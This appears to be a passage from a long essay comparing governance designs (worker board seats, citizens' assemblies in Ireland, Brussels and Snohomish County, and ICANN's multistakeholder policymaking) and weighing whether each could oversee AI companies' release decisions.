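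Giving workers half the seats on a board seems to matter more than giving them a third. Kim, Maug and Schneider (2018), in *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism*, found that skilled employees of German companies where workers held half the seats were protected from layoffs during industry downturns. In return, they earned about 3.3% less. Unskilled manual workers got no such protection. Gorton and Schmid (2004), in *Capital, Labor, and the Firm*, estimated that companies where workers held half the seats traded at a 31% discount to those where they held a third, which suggests that investors expected the extra worker seats to cost them money. Both findings are less secure than the comparison around the 1994 reform, because German law sets the number of worker seats by the size of the workforce.

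Even when workers and owners have equal numbers of seats on a board, the owners usually stay in control because they choose the chair, who breaks ties. This rule prevents deadlock, which is a serious risk on evenly divided bodies without a tie-breaker, such as the US Federal Election Commission. But it also means that workers can't block a decision the owners are determined to make.

### A workers' veto in AI companies

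Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain, wants to go further than the German system. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, Ferreras (2025) proposes that AI companies have two chambers, one representing the people who invest money and the other the people who invest their labour. Both would have to approve the main strategic decisions, and together they would choose the top managers. Ferreras compares today's companies to a Britain ruled by the House of Lords with no House of Commons.

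The proposal starts from a problem with regulation, which is that AI companies know much more about their systems than governments do, and know it sooner. Regulators may therefore ban useful things by mistake or let the companies shape the rules. Even good rules arrive late, because AI developers keep changing both what they build and what it is for. A government can require seat belts in a car because a car is a finished object. Ferreras concludes that the check has to be inside the company, where people make those choices.

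Ferreras sees workers as the obvious people to provide dissent because they understand the technology and have ethical concerns that investors may not share. Protecting whistleblowers is not enough, because they usually speak after the decision and companies can offer departing employees generous payments to sign confidentiality agreements. A workers' chamber with a veto could stop a release before it happened.

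This answers two of the weaknesses in the German evidence. Owners could not outvote the workers' chamber, and its members would know the product in detail, like the committee member who holds the missing facts about candidate C. But Ferreras offers no evidence of how such a chamber performs, and apart from worker-owned businesses, no company gives a workers' body this much legal power. The article also doesn't set a default for when the two chambers keep disagreeing, and the workers could block a release only if the default were to wait.

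More basically, workers at AI companies may not be opponents of the investors at all. Many own shares or options, which can be worth more than their salaries, so a delay that costs the investors money also costs these workers money. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. A planned sale of some of the employees' shares was in doubt at the time. Helen Toner, whom Ferreras praises as one of the best-informed voices on AI development, was one of the directors they wanted gone. A workers' chamber with a say over top managers would almost certainly have taken Altman's side.

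The letter doesn't prove that the employees cared more about money than safety, because the directors had given them very little explanation. And the employees who called in July 2026 for the capacity to pace automated AI research were asking for something that might reduce the value of their own shares. Some employees would probably use a veto as Ferreras hopes. But the hospital network that fears an attack and the union whose members may lose their jobs would have no vote in either chamber, and would have to rely on the consciences of people who are paid to build the model.

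## Citizens' assemblies with and without politicians

An AI company's workers would have a conflict of interest in judging between their employer and a hospital network. A citizens' assembly gives that role to people whom neither side pays. Its organisers choose members by lottery, known as sortition, and the members hear the opposing interests before deciding what to recommend. Most organisers exclude politicians, but Ireland has held assemblies with and without them, and Brussels routinely seats members of parliament beside citizens.

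### How an assembly works

Organisers invite thousands of households by letter or send interviewers from door to door. They then pick a group from those who agree, matching the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. A polling company recruiting for one Irish assembly knocked on every sixteenth door in an area, according to Courant's *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* (2021). A group can match the population on every chosen trait and still contain too many people who like discussing politics, because others tend to refuse. Paying members and providing childcare reduce this bias but don't remove it.

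Over several weekends the members listen to experts and question them. They discuss the evidence at tables of seven or eight, where a trained facilitator makes sure everyone gets a chance to speak. Then they draft proposals, comment on one another's drafts and vote, usually in secret. The result is nearly always advice to a government or parliament.

People with opposed interests normally appear at citizens' assemblies as witnesses. When Irish citizens considered abortion, campaigners on both sides addressed them but had no vote. The media and other outsiders left the room before the members talked among themselves, according to *Embedding Deliberation in the Political Process* (IACL-AIDC Blog, 2018). Opponents may also join an advisory group that checks the briefing papers. They can correct a mistake or complain of bias, but they can't block a recommendation.

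### Ireland with politicians, then without

After the 2008 financial crisis, Irish parties promised political reform to win back voters' trust (Saintraint and Suiter, 2024). The two parties that formed a government in 2011 disagreed about who should sit on a constitutional convention. Labour wanted equal numbers of politicians, citizens and experts, while a group of academics campaigned for citizens only. The compromise was a convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chair.

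Canada's experience was an argument for including politicians, who would presumably find a recommendation harder to ignore if they had helped to write it. In 2004 the province of British Columbia asked 160 citizens to propose a new electoral system and excluded politicians entirely. No major party campaigned in the referendum that followed, and the proposal won 58% of the vote, just short of the 60% it needed. A similar proposal in Ontario won only 37%.

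The Irish parties chose their own members of the Convention, who might therefore have acted on party instructions. But the Convention decided at its first meeting to vote by secret ballot, so no party could check how its members had voted.

The next body, the Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, had no politicians. The government gave no official reason, but Courant attributes the change to the main topic, abortion. One member of parliament told Courant that some voters would decide their vote on that issue alone. Most politicians preferred to let someone else take a public position first.

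| | Constitutional Convention, 2012–14 | Citizens' Assembly, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | A chair, 66 citizens and 33 politicians | A chair and 99 citizens |
| Agenda | Eight topics from the government, two chosen by members | Five topics from parliament |
| Best-known vote | 79% for allowing same-sex marriage | 87% against keeping the constitutional ban on abortion in full |
| Official response | Referendums on some proposals; no to new social and economic rights | A parliamentary committee's review, then a referendum |
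| Referendum result | 62% in favour, May 2015 | 66% in favour, May 2018 |

The assembly voted on abortion in several ballots. The Eighth Amendment to the Irish constitution gave a pregnant woman and the "unborn" an equal right to life. After members decided not to keep it in full, 56% voted to replace or amend it rather than delete it (98FM, *Citizen's Assembly Publishes Final Abortion Report*). They then voted 51 to 38 for a clause that would explicitly let parliament make the law on abortion (The Irish Times, *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*). A majority also wanted abortion to be available "without restriction as to reasons". The chair, Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy, promised that the report would include dissenting views (Irish Examiner, *Citizens Assembly makes historic call to legisltate for abortion*).

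Before the referendum, a parliamentary committee considered the citizens' proposal and recommended removing the amendment outright instead, according to the Oireachtas' *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution publishes report* (2017). The text voters approved in 2018 was closer to the citizens' version, since it replaced the ban with a clause letting parliament regulate abortion.

Irish opinion had been growing more liberal for years, and most parties supported same-sex marriage in 2015, so neither body should be credited with the referendum results. The assemblies probably mattered more to politicians, who learned that a cross-section of voters would support a change after hearing both sides. Anti-abortion campaigners called the 2016 assembly biased, but they lost the 2018 referendum to the whole electorate, whose right to decide was much harder to dispute.

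### Did the politicians take over?

*The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2019) examines whether politicians dominated the Convention. Three of the four researchers had advised the Convention, so they were assessing a process they had helped to design.

In public sessions, politicians tended to reach the microphone first. Discussion at the private tables was more equal. In surveys, 14% of citizens' responses and 9% of politicians' agreed that some participants tended to dominate. Note-takers at the tables ticked off 560 contributions from citizens and 356 from politicians. Farrell and colleagues describe this 61% to 39% split as a per-person comparison, but the figures are shares of the total. There were half as many politicians as citizens, so they spoke about 27% more often per head, which is noticeable but not enough to dominate the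 discussion. The counts don't measure speaking time, since a tick could stand for a long speech or a murmur of agreement.

A British experiment in 2015 had a worse result. Citizens who met with politicians were more likely than those who met without them to feel that some members dominated. The British groups met for only two weekends, whereas the Irish members had 14 months to get used to each other. One Irish politician recalled thinking the next nine months would be a disaster when a citizen asked the first meeting not to let the politicians do all the talking. By July 2013, the same politician was describing friendships at every table.

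Farrell and colleagues did find a sign that politicians influenced opinion on electoral reform, where their own jobs were at stake. Before the discussion, 71% of the citizens surveyed favoured change, compared with 43% of the politicians. Afterwards, opinion moved towards the politicians' position. But the survey covered very few people. Five of the 20 respondents who had favoured change turned against it, and two of the 11 opponents came to favour it. Good arguments may have persuaded those who turned against change, since politicians know a lot about elections.

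Even so, Farrell and colleagues draw sensible advice from this. They recommend choosing the politicians by lot too, and keeping mixed bodies away from topics in which the politicians have a vested interest. The second condition is a problem for an AI release board. Irish politicians had little personal stake in same-sex marriage, but a developer's delegate seated among citizens would be discussing the developer's own launch.

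### Members of parliament in Brussels

Brussels has made the mixed design permanent. Since 2019, its regional and French-speaking parliaments have been able to set up deliberative committees of 36 to 45 citizens and 12 to 15 members of parliament, as Simon and Vrydagh (2023) describe in *Fusing representative and deliberative democracy*. The politicians come from the standing committee that handles the subject, so those who will deal with the recommendations have heard the arguments for them. Early topics included 5G networks, homelessness and urban biodiversity.

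A topic can come from a political group or from a proposal backed by 1,000 residents over 16, including foreigners who can't vote, according to Europe Goes Local's *Let's connect and thrive together*. Citizens outnumber politicians three to one, but the citizens' votes are advisory. The politicians vote separately and in public to decide which recommendations go forward.

The rules also make it harder to shelve a report. According to Democracy Technologies, a parliamentary committee and then the full parliament must examine the recommendations, and members must justify what happens to each one. Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies (2026) published similar advice in January, suggesting that institutions give reasoned replies and that committees of citizens follow up. A parliament can still refuse every recommendation under such rules.

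Participants rated the first five committees very favourably. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Shortcut 9 Deliberative Committees* reports that 95% of the politicians said citizens contributed constructively, and 97% of all participants found the debates respectful. These opinions are good evidence that politicians and citizens can work together, but almost none about whether policy in Brussels changed. Measuring influence would require tracing each recommendation into a law or budget and checking whether the parliament had already planned to do the same thing.

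### When voters reject the result

Supporters of assemblies expect the public to trust decisions made by people like themselves. Ireland tested this again on 8 March 2024, in two referendums that grew out of another citizens-only assembly, on gender equality. In 2021 that assembly had recommended protecting families not based on marriage and replacing a constitutional clause about a woman's "life within the home" with a duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The Convention had backed changing the same clause years earlier.

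Voters rejected both amendments, although the government and most of the large parties supported them. Turnout was 44%, with 67.7% voting against the family amendment and 73.9% against the care amendment.

The government had changed the assembly's proposals before putting them to voters. Its care amendment said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families, which disability campaigners criticised as weak. Many voters also wondered what a "durable relationship" would mean in the family amendment. The assembly's defenders can therefore argue that voters never saw what its members had asked for, which is largely true on care. However, stronger wording might also have lost, since some opponents thought the amendments already went too far.

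Something similar happened to a smaller proposal in 2015, when about 73% of Irish voters refused to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21. The country approved same-sex marriage the same day, and Courant reports that most voters only discovered the second question when they arrived to vote. An assembly's members may spend months studying a subject, but the people they are meant to resemble have not heard those discussions. If a government wants its conclusions accepted, it has to give the public much of the same explanation.

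### A county decides how to use AI

The fullest recent example of an assembly on AI comes from Snohomish County, north of Seattle. Local journalists had found that city officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. The county council backed an assembly on how the county itself should use AI, and the non-profit Civic Genius ran it over three weekends in spring 2026.

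Civic Genius posted 15,000 invitations and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29 members, but New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports 40. Members included a software engineer who used AI every day and a school behavioural specialist who was "very against AI". Each member received $500.

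The speakers included university professors, leaders of AI companies and Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway who was in town. No county employees spoke, because the county executive kept them away to protect the assembly's independence. One of the council members behind the project had suggested sending IT staff. Excluding employees was probably a mistake, since the new rules would change their work. Members had just been surprised to learn that the county used an AI tool to help emergency operators decide what to ask callers, and somebody who worked with the tool could have told them how often it was wrong. An assembly can question interested witnesses and remain independent, provided that the witnesses leave before it decides.

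Recommendations needed 80% support to pass, and 35 did. Members wanted humans to make final decisions and staff to disclose when they used AI to answer emails. They also called for an oversight board of technical experts, community members and county employees. A proposal that AI should help county staff but never replace a whole department or type of job got 79%, which was one vote short if all 29 members voted. The high threshold makes it hard to dismiss the successful proposals as one faction's work, but it also let six of the 29 members block a measure to protect jobs. The final report separately listed proposals with between 50% and 80% support, so the county could still see them.

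The evidence that members changed their minds is anecdotal. The software engineer had begun to think more about social effects and fairness. Another member had arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI at all, but came to see its value for services such as translation. A few interviews can't show whether the group as a whole changed its views, or in which direction.

It is also too early to credit the assembly with a change in policy. The council recognised its work in July (Richmond 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*) and was expected to say which proposals it would adopt and why, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*. New America's notice for a November discussion of the project described the recommendations but mentioned no new county rule.

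### When AI companies pay for the public's advice

Companies have mostly used deliberative polls, which are shorter than assemblies and involve more people. Participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again. Good polls also survey a control group that doesn't deliberate, so that researchers can separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of news during the same period. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an October 2025 poll about Colorado's AI law. The poll compared 202 participants from across the United States with a control group of 273, and 52 participants from Colorado with a control group of 67.

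The following month the lab ran an online forum on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The participants were 503 people in the United States and India. Academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing papers, and some also answered participants' questions. Possible critics of the companies could therefore influence what participants read, but they had no vote.

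*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants were comfortable with AI agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. The paper gives no before-and-after figures, so the size of any shift is unclear, and it names no product that a company changed as a result.

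The companies could easily accept these findings, since none would stop them from selling agents and a careful developer would probably have its agents ask before a purchase anyway. That doesn't make the participants' views less sincere. But a forum about how agents should behave leaves out whether companies are releasing them too quickly, the question on which the companies' interests differ most from other people's.

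Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 people to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training an AI model, according to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*. Anthropic decided which of the resulting principles to use, and later added one, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

### Citizens as judges between interests

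The main argument for letting citizens judge is that they have no obvious stake in the outcome. Al Hleileh, a technology executive who addressed the Snohomish assembly, noticed that members had no budget or institutional position to defend. They asked who would be accountable when an algorithm influenced a decision about a permit or a benefit, and what would happen to their data if a supplier was sold. On the imaginary release board, such people could hear the developer, the hospital network and the union and then choose between them. No party would have a veto or a vote to trade for a favour. Independent chairs, like those the European Union used in drafting its AI code, do a similar job with far fewer people by hearing opponents and then deciding.

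Political theorists have proposed citizens' assemblies for the largest AI decisions. Landemore and Tasioulas, in *We need to democratize AI*, argue that OpenAI's directors failed to remove Sam Altman partly because they lacked legitimacy, and that citizens' assemblies could hold such companies to account. An assembly would have had a better claim to speak for the public than four directors who barely explained their decision. But most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and could have made the same threat to an assembly.

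*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, goes further and proposes a global assembly. It argues that AI companies and the governments of the United States and China would all be better off developing AI more slowly together, but that each will keep racing if it doubts the others will hold back. They need someone every side trusts to confirm that the others are keeping to the pace. Inspectors who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own limits can't reassure a rival government. An assembly drawn from the whole world might be more credible, but its members would also have to rely on inspectors, because they couldn't see inside a data centre themselves. The assembly would therefore mainly help by deciding who inspects and by what standard.

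The role of experts is a more general difficulty. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose 2026) proposes that the public set values and priorities and that experts work out how to apply them. Rose, who used to run such projects at Meta, is right that experts have no special authority on how much risk a hospital's patients should bear. In practice, though, the two jobs are hard to separate. One group in Snohomish wanted the county to stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while other members preferred 5%. Choosing between these limits is a value judgement, but a sensible choice depends on what counts as an error, how serious it is, and how often people make the same error. Whoever supplies those facts strongly influences the answer, which is a good reason to let opponents check each other's evidence before the citizens see it.

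Assemblies are also slow. The Irish citizens spent five weekends on abortion over about five months, and the referendum came a year after they finished. A developer with a model ready for release won't wait that long, and a hospital might be attacked sooner. Citizens could still set a rule in advance, such as how much time hospitals should get to repair their systems when a model passes a certain test of hacking ability. A small expert body could then apply the rule to each model within days.

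Control of the agenda is harder to fix. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the Irish Convention remained top-down, because the government chose most of the topics and was free to reject the results. In Snohomish, several members wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, but facilitators kept steering them back to the county's own use of AI. These members wrote their proposals in their own time, and after some argument the organisers printed them as an appendix. If an AI developer paid for an assembly on how to release its next model, the views of members who thought it should not be released at all could also be confined to an appendix. Letting the developer's opponents help to write the question would protect against this better than adding more citizens.

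## ICANN and the management of internet names

Opponents have written the rules for internet names together since 1998, when the US government backed the creation of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California. ICANN decides which generic endings, such as .org or .africa, exist and who runs them. It also coordinates the numerical addresses that computers use to find each other, but it doesn't control what people publish.

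An internet address has to lead to the same place wherever someone types it. ICANN makes this possible by managing the root zone, a single master list that directs computers to the registry, the organisation in charge of each ending, such as .com. Registries sell names through retailers called registrars. Both sign contracts with ICANN, pay it fees and agree to follow policies it adopts later. A registry that breaks its contract can lose its ending, so ICANN can enforce many of its rules without a law.

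ICANN is a multistakeholder body, in which governments, companies, technical experts and civil society groups take part. Registries and registrars want to sell names cheaply, and every check on a customer takes staff time. Trademark owners want to know quickly who has registered a name that imitates theirs. Non-commercial users, such as charities and privacy campaigners, worry that the same information would expose a dissident or a volunteer to harassment. Governments want police to be able to trace criminals, and many dislike sharing decisions about a public resource with private companies.

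### Twenty votes in two houses

The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) is the part of ICANN that makes policy for generic domain endings (GNSO, 2026). Countries mostly set their own rules for endings such as .de. The GNSO's council has 20 voting members in two houses.

| House | Members | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Companies under contract to ICANN | Registries | 3 |
| | Registrars | 3 |
| | An appointee of ICANN's nominating committee | 1 |
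| Everyone else | Businesses, trademark owners and internet service providers | 6 |
| | Non-commercial users | 6 |
| | An appointee of ICANN's nominating committee | 1 |

Most decisions need a majority in each house, four votes of seven in one and seven of 13 in the other. Trademark owners and privacy campaigners both sit in the larger house. If its six commercial and six non-commercial members vote as opposing blocs, the appointee, who answers to no group, casts the deciding vote.

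Starting work on a policy takes far fewer votes than adopting one. Nine members of the larger house can open a policy process without any votes from the registries and registrars. But a policy that puts new obligations on those companies needs two-thirds of both houses, or three-quarters of one and more than half of the other, so at least four of the seven members of the companies' house must agree. The registrars have only three votes and can't block such a policy alone, but they can block it together with the registries. Under the same rules, a release board for AI models would let the hospitals and the union force an inquiry, while the developers could still block any new duty.

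### Consensus, advice and rejection

Working groups draft most policies, and their members don't normally vote. After a discussion the chair judges how far the group agrees, publishes that judgement, listens to objections and revises it until the group accepts it. "Full consensus" means that nobody spoke against a recommendation in its last readings. "Consensus" means that only a small minority disagrees. The lower levels are "strong support but significant opposition" and "divergence", in which no position has strong support. Members can publish a minority view, and several together can appeal to the council against the chair's judgement.

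One stubborn person therefore can't stop a policy. The drawback is that a lot depends on the chair's judgment, because the GNSO doesn't define how small a "small minority" has to be.

The council sends its recommendations to ICANN's board of directors. Under the bylaws, the board has to adopt a policy that a council supermajority approved unless more than two-thirds of the directors find it against the interests of ICANN or its community. If the council approved the policy by less than a supermajority, a simple majority of the directors can reject it. The board can't rewrite a policy itself. It has to explain its objections to the council, which can then develop supplemental recommendations (GNSO Council 2026) for the board to vote on.

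Governments have no votes on the council or the board. They sit on the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), whose advice isn't binding. If no government formally objects to a piece of advice, the board needs 60% of its votes to reject it and has to look for a compromise. But governments often fail to reach that consensus, or don't try. When 67 of them met in Bali in October 2026, they asked for registrars to check owners' details before a new name goes live. According to Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen*, their statement contained no formal consensus advice, and neither did the one from their June meeting.

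### Who may look up a domain's owner

Until 2018 a public directory called WHOIS showed who had registered a domain, usually giving the owner's name, postal address, email address and telephone number. Police, trademark lawyers and spammers all relied on it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. About a week before, ICANN's board adopted emergency rules that let registrars hide most personal data.

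The emergency rules could last only a year, which gave the opposed groups a deadline for agreeing on a replacement, and they largely met it. They settled which data registrars should collect and which to hide, and the board acted on their 29 recommendations in May 2019, according to a staff briefing by ICANN (2026). ICANN then took almost five years to turn the agreement into a published policy.

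The groups had postponed the harder question of how outsiders with a good reason could get the hidden data. This time they faced no deadline. Until they agreed, each registrar would decide for itself whether to answer a request, which suited the registrars and people worried about privacy much better than it suited investigators.

In September 2020 the council approved 18 recommendations for a permanent system. People who had proved their identity would send requests through a central gateway, and registrars would still make most of the decisions. According to the GAC's *Registration Data Issues*, governments had already published a dissent, and the council itself asked to discuss with the board whether the system could cover its costs. ICANN's staff then spent most of a year on estimates and concluded in January 2022 that the system would cost $20–27 million to build and between $14 million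 and $107 million a year to run, depending on how many people used it. The council asked the board to pause while ICANN tried something simpler.

The trial, called the Registration Data Request Service, opened in November 2023. It gave everyone the same request form, but registrars could choose whether to take part. In two years it received more than 3,700 requests. Registrars approved 26% and denied 55%, while the rest were partly approved or concerned data already public, according to VPNLab.io's *Domain regulator ICANN tests fast police access to hidden domain owner data* (2026). The 80 registrars participating at the end of the trial covered 46% of domains.

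By the lowest estimate, running the full system for two years would have cost about $7,500 for each request the trial received, so the delay may have saved ICANN from building something very wasteful. But the low demand doesn't prove that few people need the data, because requesters had little reason to use a form that more than half the market ignored and that usually produced a refusal. A registrar may refuse a request because it is badly justified or because answering it is a nuisance, so the refusals are ambiguous too. The trial was meant to collect data on use, and it would have settled more if the groups had first agreed what level of use or refusal would count against each side's proposal, as the rival scientists did. Governments had asked in June 2022 for specific goals and a clear account of what would follow.

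### What each group wanted, and what they got

After the trial, the groups still disagreed about who should have to take part and who should pay:

- OpenSRS, which sells domains wholesale and belongs to the registrar Tucows, wanted participation to stay voluntary. It also wanted the people requesting data to pay, because any money from registrars ultimately comes from domain owners.
- Business users wanted the trial service to continue until ICANN had a stronger one with more registrars in it, according to the Business Constituency's *BC Comment on RDRS Policy Alignment Analysis* (2025).
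- The International Trademark Association, INTA, opposed keeping the trial service and wanted a realistic replacement. It complained of more than a decade of failed policymaking on the subject.
- Non-commercial users have generally argued that someone should weigh each request against the owner's privacy, and have resisted automatic disclosure.
- Governments wanted all registrars to take part. They also wanted to reach the customers behind privacy and proxy services, which put their own details in the directory in place of the owner's.

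In March 2026 the ICANN board declined to adopt the 18 recommendations. The GNSO Council's own committee had advised it to ask for the rejection. Under the bylaws, rejection was the way to reopen a finished package. The council stressed that nobody should use the reopening to "relitigate carefully drafted compromises". Governments had worried that a blanket rejection would put all the earlier work in doubt.

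In *GNSO Expedited Policy Development Process (EPDP) Phase 2 Final Report*, the board's chair, Tripti Sinha (2026), asked that all registrars have to take part in the new version, and that the rules explain how to request data hidden behind a registrar's own privacy or proxy service. Sinha also asked for a deadline for registrars to give substantive answers to urgent requests from people whose identity has been checked, and for a way to check the identity of police officers, and later of other users.

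A new team is now revising the recommendations. It has places for every main group, including one for governments, and aims for full consensus. If it can't reach consensus, its leader will report how much agreement there was, and the council will decide. According to ICANN's *Notes and Action Items* (2026), the team worked at its June meetings on the five hardest recommendations, which concern identity checks, the priority of requests, registrars' decisions and response times. The result is due in February 2027, almost nine years after the European law took effect.

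ICANN has moved a little faster on urgent cases. Since May 2026 its policy has required registries and registrars to respond within 24 hours to authenticated requests for domain registration data that involve a threat to life, serious injury, critical infrastructure or child exploitation. ICANN won't enforce this requirement until it can verify that a request comes from the police. According to CircleID's *ICANN to Test FBI and INTERPOL Authentication Systems for Domain Registration Data*, tests with identity systems run by the FBI and INTERPOL were due to begin in December 2026, but without live requests. Verified officers will have no automatic right to the data, because registrars will still judge each request.

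European governments have used the law where ICANN has made no progress. They want registrars to publish the contact data of companies, which have weaker claims to privacy than people do. In August 2026 Sinha replied that ICANN's policy would not change. But a European cybersecurity directive requires member states to make registries publish data that isn't personal, and Germany's .de registry has shown company data since December 2025, as Domain Brief's *Bei der Unterscheidung juristischer Personen bleibt vorerst alles beim Alten* reports. Groups that lose inside ICANN may not accept the result if they can turn to a parliament.

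The dispute fits a complaint by Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, that ICANN treats all voices as equal, "no matter how radical or self-interested", and has poorly developed ways to break deadlock or assert the public interest. The board can reject a policy but can't write a better one, so when it refuses, the problem goes back to the people who disagreed. It is less clear what asserting the public interest would have meant here, because a crime victim and a dissident are both members of the public and need opposite rules. An arbiter with the power to impose a compromise could have ended the argument years ago, but either the victim or the dissident would still have lost.

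### The attempted sale of .org

Registries and registrars supply most of ICANN's money, which gives them an obvious way to influence it. A sale that began in November 2019 tested whether ICANN would oppose a registry's owner. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the internet's development, agreed to sell the Public Interest Registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The registry runs .org, which has more than ten million names.

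There were warning signs of capture. In June 2019 ICANN had removed the limit on yearly price rises for .org, although nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. Fadi Chehadé, a former chief executive of ICANN, was advising Ethos. Charities feared that an owner with investors to repay would raise prices or give in more easily to demands to take down their sites. Ethos responded by promising to limit price increases and set up an advisory council.

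Hundreds of non-profit organisations campaigned against the sale, and members of Congress questioned it. On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, urged ICANN to refuse. The board refused on 30 April, objecting to the replacement of a non-profit owner with one answerable to investors and to the $360 million of debt the deal would have placed on the registry.

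A fully captured ICANN would probably have approved the sale, but the seats on the council did little to stop it. The sale was a matter of contract between ICANN and the registry, so the council's non-commercial members had no vote on it and had to campaign like everyone else. Outside pressure, including from an official with legal power over ICANN, seems to have mattered more. The limit on price rises did not return, so the registry could still charge more under its old owner.

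### The record of independent reviews

People who think ICANN has broken its own rules can take it to a panel of outside arbitrators. Sophia Bekele (2026), in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, uses these cases to argue that the multistakeholder model can hide capture. Her own organisation, DotConnectAfrica, brought one of them over its application to run .africa, and the panel found that ICANN's board had violated its bylaws in handling it. A rival backed by the African Union still got .africa. Bekele also alleges misconduct by ICANN's staff, but a court ended her lawsuit on procedural grounds before the evidence could be tested at trial.

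Her other examples follow a similar pattern. Dot Registry won its review and $235,000 in fees but still couldn't get .inc, .llc or .llp. The registrar Namecheap challenged the removal of price limits on .org and other endings. It won on its complaint about transparency, but the contracts did not change. A case over .persiangulf collapsed in January 2026 after 11 years because the company that brought it had not legally existed since 2018.

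The cases show that winning a review may achieve very little, and Bekele puts the cost of bringing one in the millions of dollars. This is a serious weakness for any group that accepts a seat believing it can appeal. The cases are weaker evidence of capture, because they did not all benefit the same interest. The beneficiaries include a rival applicant backed by governments, registries free to raise prices, and sometimes only ICANN's staff and board, who avoided reversing a decision. Bekele also chose the examples, and people satisfied with ICANN's decisions had no reason to ask for a review.

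A less visible kind of dominance may be more common. *Revitalising Global Internet Governance* (McCarthy 2022), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, found that small groups of dedicated or like-minded people dominate internet bodies too easily, that decisions are taking longer and that volunteers are burning out. Anyone may join most working groups, but a registry can pay an employee to attend for years and a small charity usually can't. According to Domain Brief's *Samantha Demetriou von Verisign führt den GNSO Council*, the council's choice for chair in October 2026 was Samantha Demetriou, who manages the registry company Verisign's work with ICANN. The council's other house had put forward a candidate from the business users. The previous chair came from that house, so the election alone doesn't show that the companies are in control.

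### A working system without state control

ICANN's defenders point out that internet names work for billions of people every day, and that the internet has not split into rival systems in which the same address leads to different places. In 2002 ICANN's president called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it. They didn't, and in 2016 the US government gave up its remaining oversight.

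Milton Mueller, who has studied ICANN for decades, argued for this independence in a speech published by the Internet Governance Project (2024). He said that if 193 states each claimed authority over names, they would fragment the internet and bring their conflicts into it. ICANN has "ugly and inefficient aspects", but the known alternatives seem worse. After Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domain endings, which McCarthy estimates would have blocked about five million sites. ICANN expressed support for Ukraine but refused. Refusing would have been much harder for a body controlled by one government or alliance.

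This supports keeping states at a distance more than it supports seating opponents together. The root zone kept working throughout the dispute over personal data because the engineers who run it didn't need the trademark lawyers and privacy campaigners to agree. Giving opponents seats may have kept those groups inside one organisation, where a company or government that disliked a policy could try to change it instead of building its own system.

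Mueller also dislikes the word "multistakeholder", because it describes who attends a meeting rather than who decides. In his view it falsely suggests that everyone has a reason to cooperate. Chatham House begins its criticism from a similar point but wants a stronger way of asserting the public interest, while Mueller wants the internet community to defend its power to govern itself.

### Would the model fit AI?

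In *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* (2023), Konstantinos Komaitis argued for applying three lessons from the internet to AI: people with different knowledge should work on the problem together, poorer countries should take part from the start, and civil society should have a seat. Komaitis credits civil society groups with balancing the commercial aims of companies against the political aims of states.

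In March 2026 the question led to an argument between Bekele and Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford University who serves on ICANN's nominating committee. In *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, published on CircleID, Mok wrote that internet governance worked because conditions were unusually favourable. The US government wanted to hand over control, respected engineers were ready to design the institutions, and fees from unique names paid for them. People also wanted a single internet, whereas hardly anyone wants a single AI, and governments that worry about a fragmented internet are often happy to have their own AI system.

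Bekele read this as a proposal to copy ICANN, and replied that its narrow technical mandate and weak remedies made it a poor template. Mok answered that he had meant the opposite. Bekele then quoted a 2024 post in which Mok had called ICANN a "potential model". By the end, neither was recommending that AI governance copy ICANN, but they still disagreed about its record. Mok thinks civil society has at least had a place in ICANN from the beginning, unlike in AI, but Bekele thinks that place has often been worth little.

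The harder obstacle is that a technical standard is shared, while an AI model is privately owned. An open standard is a published rule that anyone's product can follow. Rival companies still want the same one, because a website that only some browsers can find is worth less to everybody. Even then, agreement isn't certain. Industry and privacy groups, for example, failed to finish a standard on web tracking. An AI model is a product that its owner can sell without any rival's cooperation. Some companies let people download their models, but as Mok points out, this has nothing to do with open standards. People get a copy of the product but no common rule for making one.

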